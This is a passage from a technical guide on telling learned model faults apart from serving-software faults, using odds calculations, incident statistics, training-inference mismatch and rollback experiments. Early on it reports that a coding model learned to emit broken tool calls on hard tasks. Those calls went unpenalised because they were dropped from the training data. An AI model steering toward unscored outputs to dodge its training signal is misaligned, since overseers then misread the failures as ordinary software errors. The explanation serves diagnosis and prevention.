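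- **A habit can spread beyond the setting that had the reward.** An engineer who took goblin replies from outside the Nerdy setting and scored them only with the rewards for ordinary conversation might have found no advantage. The test has to include the rewards from every setting.
- **The reward may be unable to see the damage.** The object detector used to train image generators often gave clean and distorted pictures the same score. A server error that distorted pictures in a similar way could leave that score unchanged.
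- **A software fault can remove a restraint.** When Facebook's demotions failed, the posts that rose were ones with high predicted engagement, so the ranking score of what people saw could have gone up.
- **Training on examples can cause a learned fault without any reward.** The resulting output may score badly, like the repetitive Japanese text from the small model trained on worked solutions.

Training can also encourage a fault by leaving it unscored. Cursor, the company that makes the coding model Composer, had been discarding training examples with broken tool calls, so these calls never received a negative reward. Composer learned to produce them on tasks where it was likely to fail. To a user or engineer, a broken call looks like an ordinary software error.

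Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at a hard task. A real attempt then averages −0.6. Training lowers the probability of real attempts, and some of that probability can move to broken tool calls, which are dropped from the training data and so earn no penalty. An audit of only the remaining examples would find no broken calls. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples.

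### How likely a learned fault is before any test

How much a test result should change an engineer's mind depends partly on how common learned faults are. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed almost 15 years of outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. According to *Data Distribution Shifts and Monitoring*, 60 of the 96 failures had causes not directly related to machine learning, such as a scheduler error or a faulty join between data sources.

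That leaves 36 failures, or 37.5%. *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021) gives different figures for the same review, with 30% of failures "inherent to ML" and 40% inherent to distributed systems, though the categories may not be the same. Either way, learned faults should make up only part of the machine-learning share, because it also includes problems with data collection and differences between training and serving software.

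Odds of 1 to 9 for a learned fault would mean that about 10 of the 96 failures came from training. That is a reasonable starting point for an example, but the review does not report the actual number, and its pipeline may be a poor guide to a modern chatbot.

Newer figures from Microsoft don't establish how common learned faults are. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute about 60% of their incidents to the software that runs the model and about 20% to infrastructure. However, they list an error code for all 156 incidents, so the sample seems to leave out bad text that the server marked as a success. Chen and colleagues include such text in their category for invalid output, which makes up 14.5% of incidents and covers poor answers and faulty filters. Their root causes are infrastructure (27.2%), configuration (24.5%), code bugs (21.5%), customers' usage (14.1%) and operators' errors (12.7%).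 They have no category for faults learned in training, so the study can't show that such faults are rare.

The odds should also depend on what has changed recently. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, writes that once models are stable, quality problems often come from systems issues such as serving configuration. If the weights haven't changed for a month, a fault that began yesterday is probably in the software, although a new kind of request can expose an old weakness. If a new checkpoint went live an hour before the fault, odds of 1 to 9 are probably too low.

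### Combining the results

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result favors one cause over the other. It is the chance of that result if the fault is learned, divided by its chance if the fault is in the software. To update the odds that the fault is learned, the investigator multiplies them by this ratio.

Suppose the fault also appears on the reference implementation. If that happens with 95% of learned faults and 5% of software faults, the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. The previous checkpoint then works on the current servers. If that happens with 90% of learned faults and 10% of software faults, the ratio is 9. These percentages are invented, but they show the calculation:

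after the reference test: 1/9 × 19 ≈ 2.1, or about 2 to 1

after the checkpoint test: 19/9 × 9 = 19, or 19 to 1.

The probability of a learned fault rises from 10% to 68% after the first result and to 95% after the second. Neither result would be enough on its own. The checkpoint test alone would raise the probability from 10% to only 50%.

The calculation assumes that no single problem can make both tests wrong. A damaged model file breaks this assumption. If the reference implementation loads the same file, the fault appears there too, and the previous checkpoint works because its file is intact. Both results then suggest that training is the cause, although the actual cause is the software that converted the file.

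If damaged files are common among the software faults that pass the reference test, far more than 10% of those faults will also pass the checkpoint test.

| Share of those software faults that also pass the checkpoint test | Ratio for the checkpoint test | Final odds | Probability of a learned fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent tests) | 9 | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
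| 90% | 1 | 2.1 to 1 | 68% |

At 90%, the checkpoint test adds no information. Loading the original training checkpoint on the reference implementation would be more useful than repeating either test, because it would remove the weakness they share.

The ratios are hard to know, but a company could estimate them by running the tests on past faults with known causes. If one of 20 past software faults gave the misleading result, the best estimate of the rate of misleading results is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 25%. At 25%, the ratio of 19 would drop to about 4. It seems better to treat the odds as a check on overconfidence than as a precise measurement.

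### When software changes what the model learns

Some faults begin in the training software and end up in the model's weights. A company typically uses a fast program to generate replies during training and a separate program to calculate the changes to the weights. The two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same reply, so the model is trained on replies that, by the second program's calculations, came from a slightly different model.

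Small differences in token probabilities can add up over a long reply. If one program gives every token a probability 0.1% higher than the other does, the probabilities of a 1,000-token reply differ by a factor of 1.001^1000, or about 2.7. If the differences are randomly positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and the typical gap is about 3%.

*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces part of the mismatch to where in the calculation each program rounds its numbers, and warns that the mismatch can make performance collapse during training. According to *Beyond Precision* (2026), the mismatch also changes as training proceeds, and a surge in average reply length gives early warning of instability. The paper proposes adjusting the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, when the surge appears.

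A checkpoint damaged in this way would fail on every server and on the reference implementation, while the previous checkpoint would work. A fault caused by the reward would give the same results, but the last test can tell the two apart if the damaged checkpoint's bad outputs score poorly. Low scores on a learned fault are a reason to check the training logs for sudden changes in reply length and for disagreement between the two programs. Rewriting the reward would not prevent this fault from returning in the next run.

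Quality can also drop without a bug in either program. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) describes a "deployment gap", in which weights tuned with the training software may not be the best ones for the serving software. An engineer would probably see slightly worse results on every server than on the training software, with a steady difference from the day of release. The paper argues that corrections to the training algorithm can't close this gap, and that closing it requires removing the numerical mismatch between the two programs.

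### Faults that nobody can reproduce

Failing to reproduce a fault is weak evidence about its cause if the test conditions differed from those in which it occurred. If 1,000 replays produce no bad replies, the true rate in those test conditions is probably below 0.3%. The rate on a busy server with a full cache could still be much higher.

With a complete record, an engineer can investigate a fault that happened only once by scoring the saved tokens on the reference implementation. If the tokens are very unlikely there and the saved input is intact, the weights are probably not the cause. If the record is incomplete, the practical response is to add the missing fields to the logs and wait for another case.

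A company can act before it knows the cause, as Anthropic did with its precautionary rollback on Sonnet 4. The incident report should then list the cause as unconfirmed. Otherwise, a team that later uses past incidents to estimate how likely each cause is would treat a guess as a confirmed cause.

### First remedies and the rollback test

| Diagnosis | First remedy | What should happen next |
|---|---|---|
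| Serving fault | Move traffic to healthy servers, or roll back the server software | The fault stops with the same weights |
| Product-layer fault | Revert the instruction, memory or display change | The fault stops with the same weights and servers |
| Reward-caused fault | Restore the last good checkpoint, then correct the reward before training again | The fault stops with the old weights and stays away after retraining |
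| Learned fault from training examples | Restore the last good checkpoint, then correct the examples | The same |
| Numerical mismatch during training | Restore a checkpoint from before the instability, then align the two programs | A new run stays stable with the same reward |
| Cause unknown | Revert the most suspicious recent change and keep full logs | The result raises or lowers the odds for that change |

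Restoring an old checkpoint comes before retraining because it is much faster. Murphy and Underwood write that building a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months, and that even a change to the standing instructions can take days or weeks to make and test properly. Serving faults may not need a new release at first. Only about 28% of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied required an urgent code fix, and engineers ended many of the others by rerouting traffic, moving work between machines or adding capacity.

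A rollback can help show whether the software or the training caused a fault, if the engineer writes down the expected result beforehand. Rolling back only the weights should end a learned fault but leave most serving faults in place, while rolling back only the server software should end most serving faults but leave a learned fault in place. A company that reverts everything at once may help its users sooner, but it then has to do the separate rollbacks on test traffic to learn the cause.

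A fault that stops after a rollback might have stopped anyway, as about a fifth of the incidents in the study by Chen and colleagues did. If the fault is mild enough to leave in place for an hour, the company can roll back a random half of the traffic and compare the halves over the same period. With 5,000 replies in each half, a fault that affects 2% of replies should appear about 100 times in the unchanged half. If it appears only five times in the rolled-back half, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance or a general recovery.

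As in a canary release, each conversation should stay with one version, so the comparison should use only new conversations. Afterwards, the engineer can run the suspect version again on a fixed set of test prompts, where no user will see the fault. If the fault returns, the evidence that this version causes it is much stronger.

Even rolling back a single part can leave the exact cause uncertain. In one incident Chen and colleagues describe, engineers stopped an error for users in certain regions by restoring an older version of the software that runs the model. The cause was an incompatibility between that software and the code for fine-tuning models, so changing either one might have fixed it. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents they studied, but only 7.6% of the incidents ended with a change to the code.
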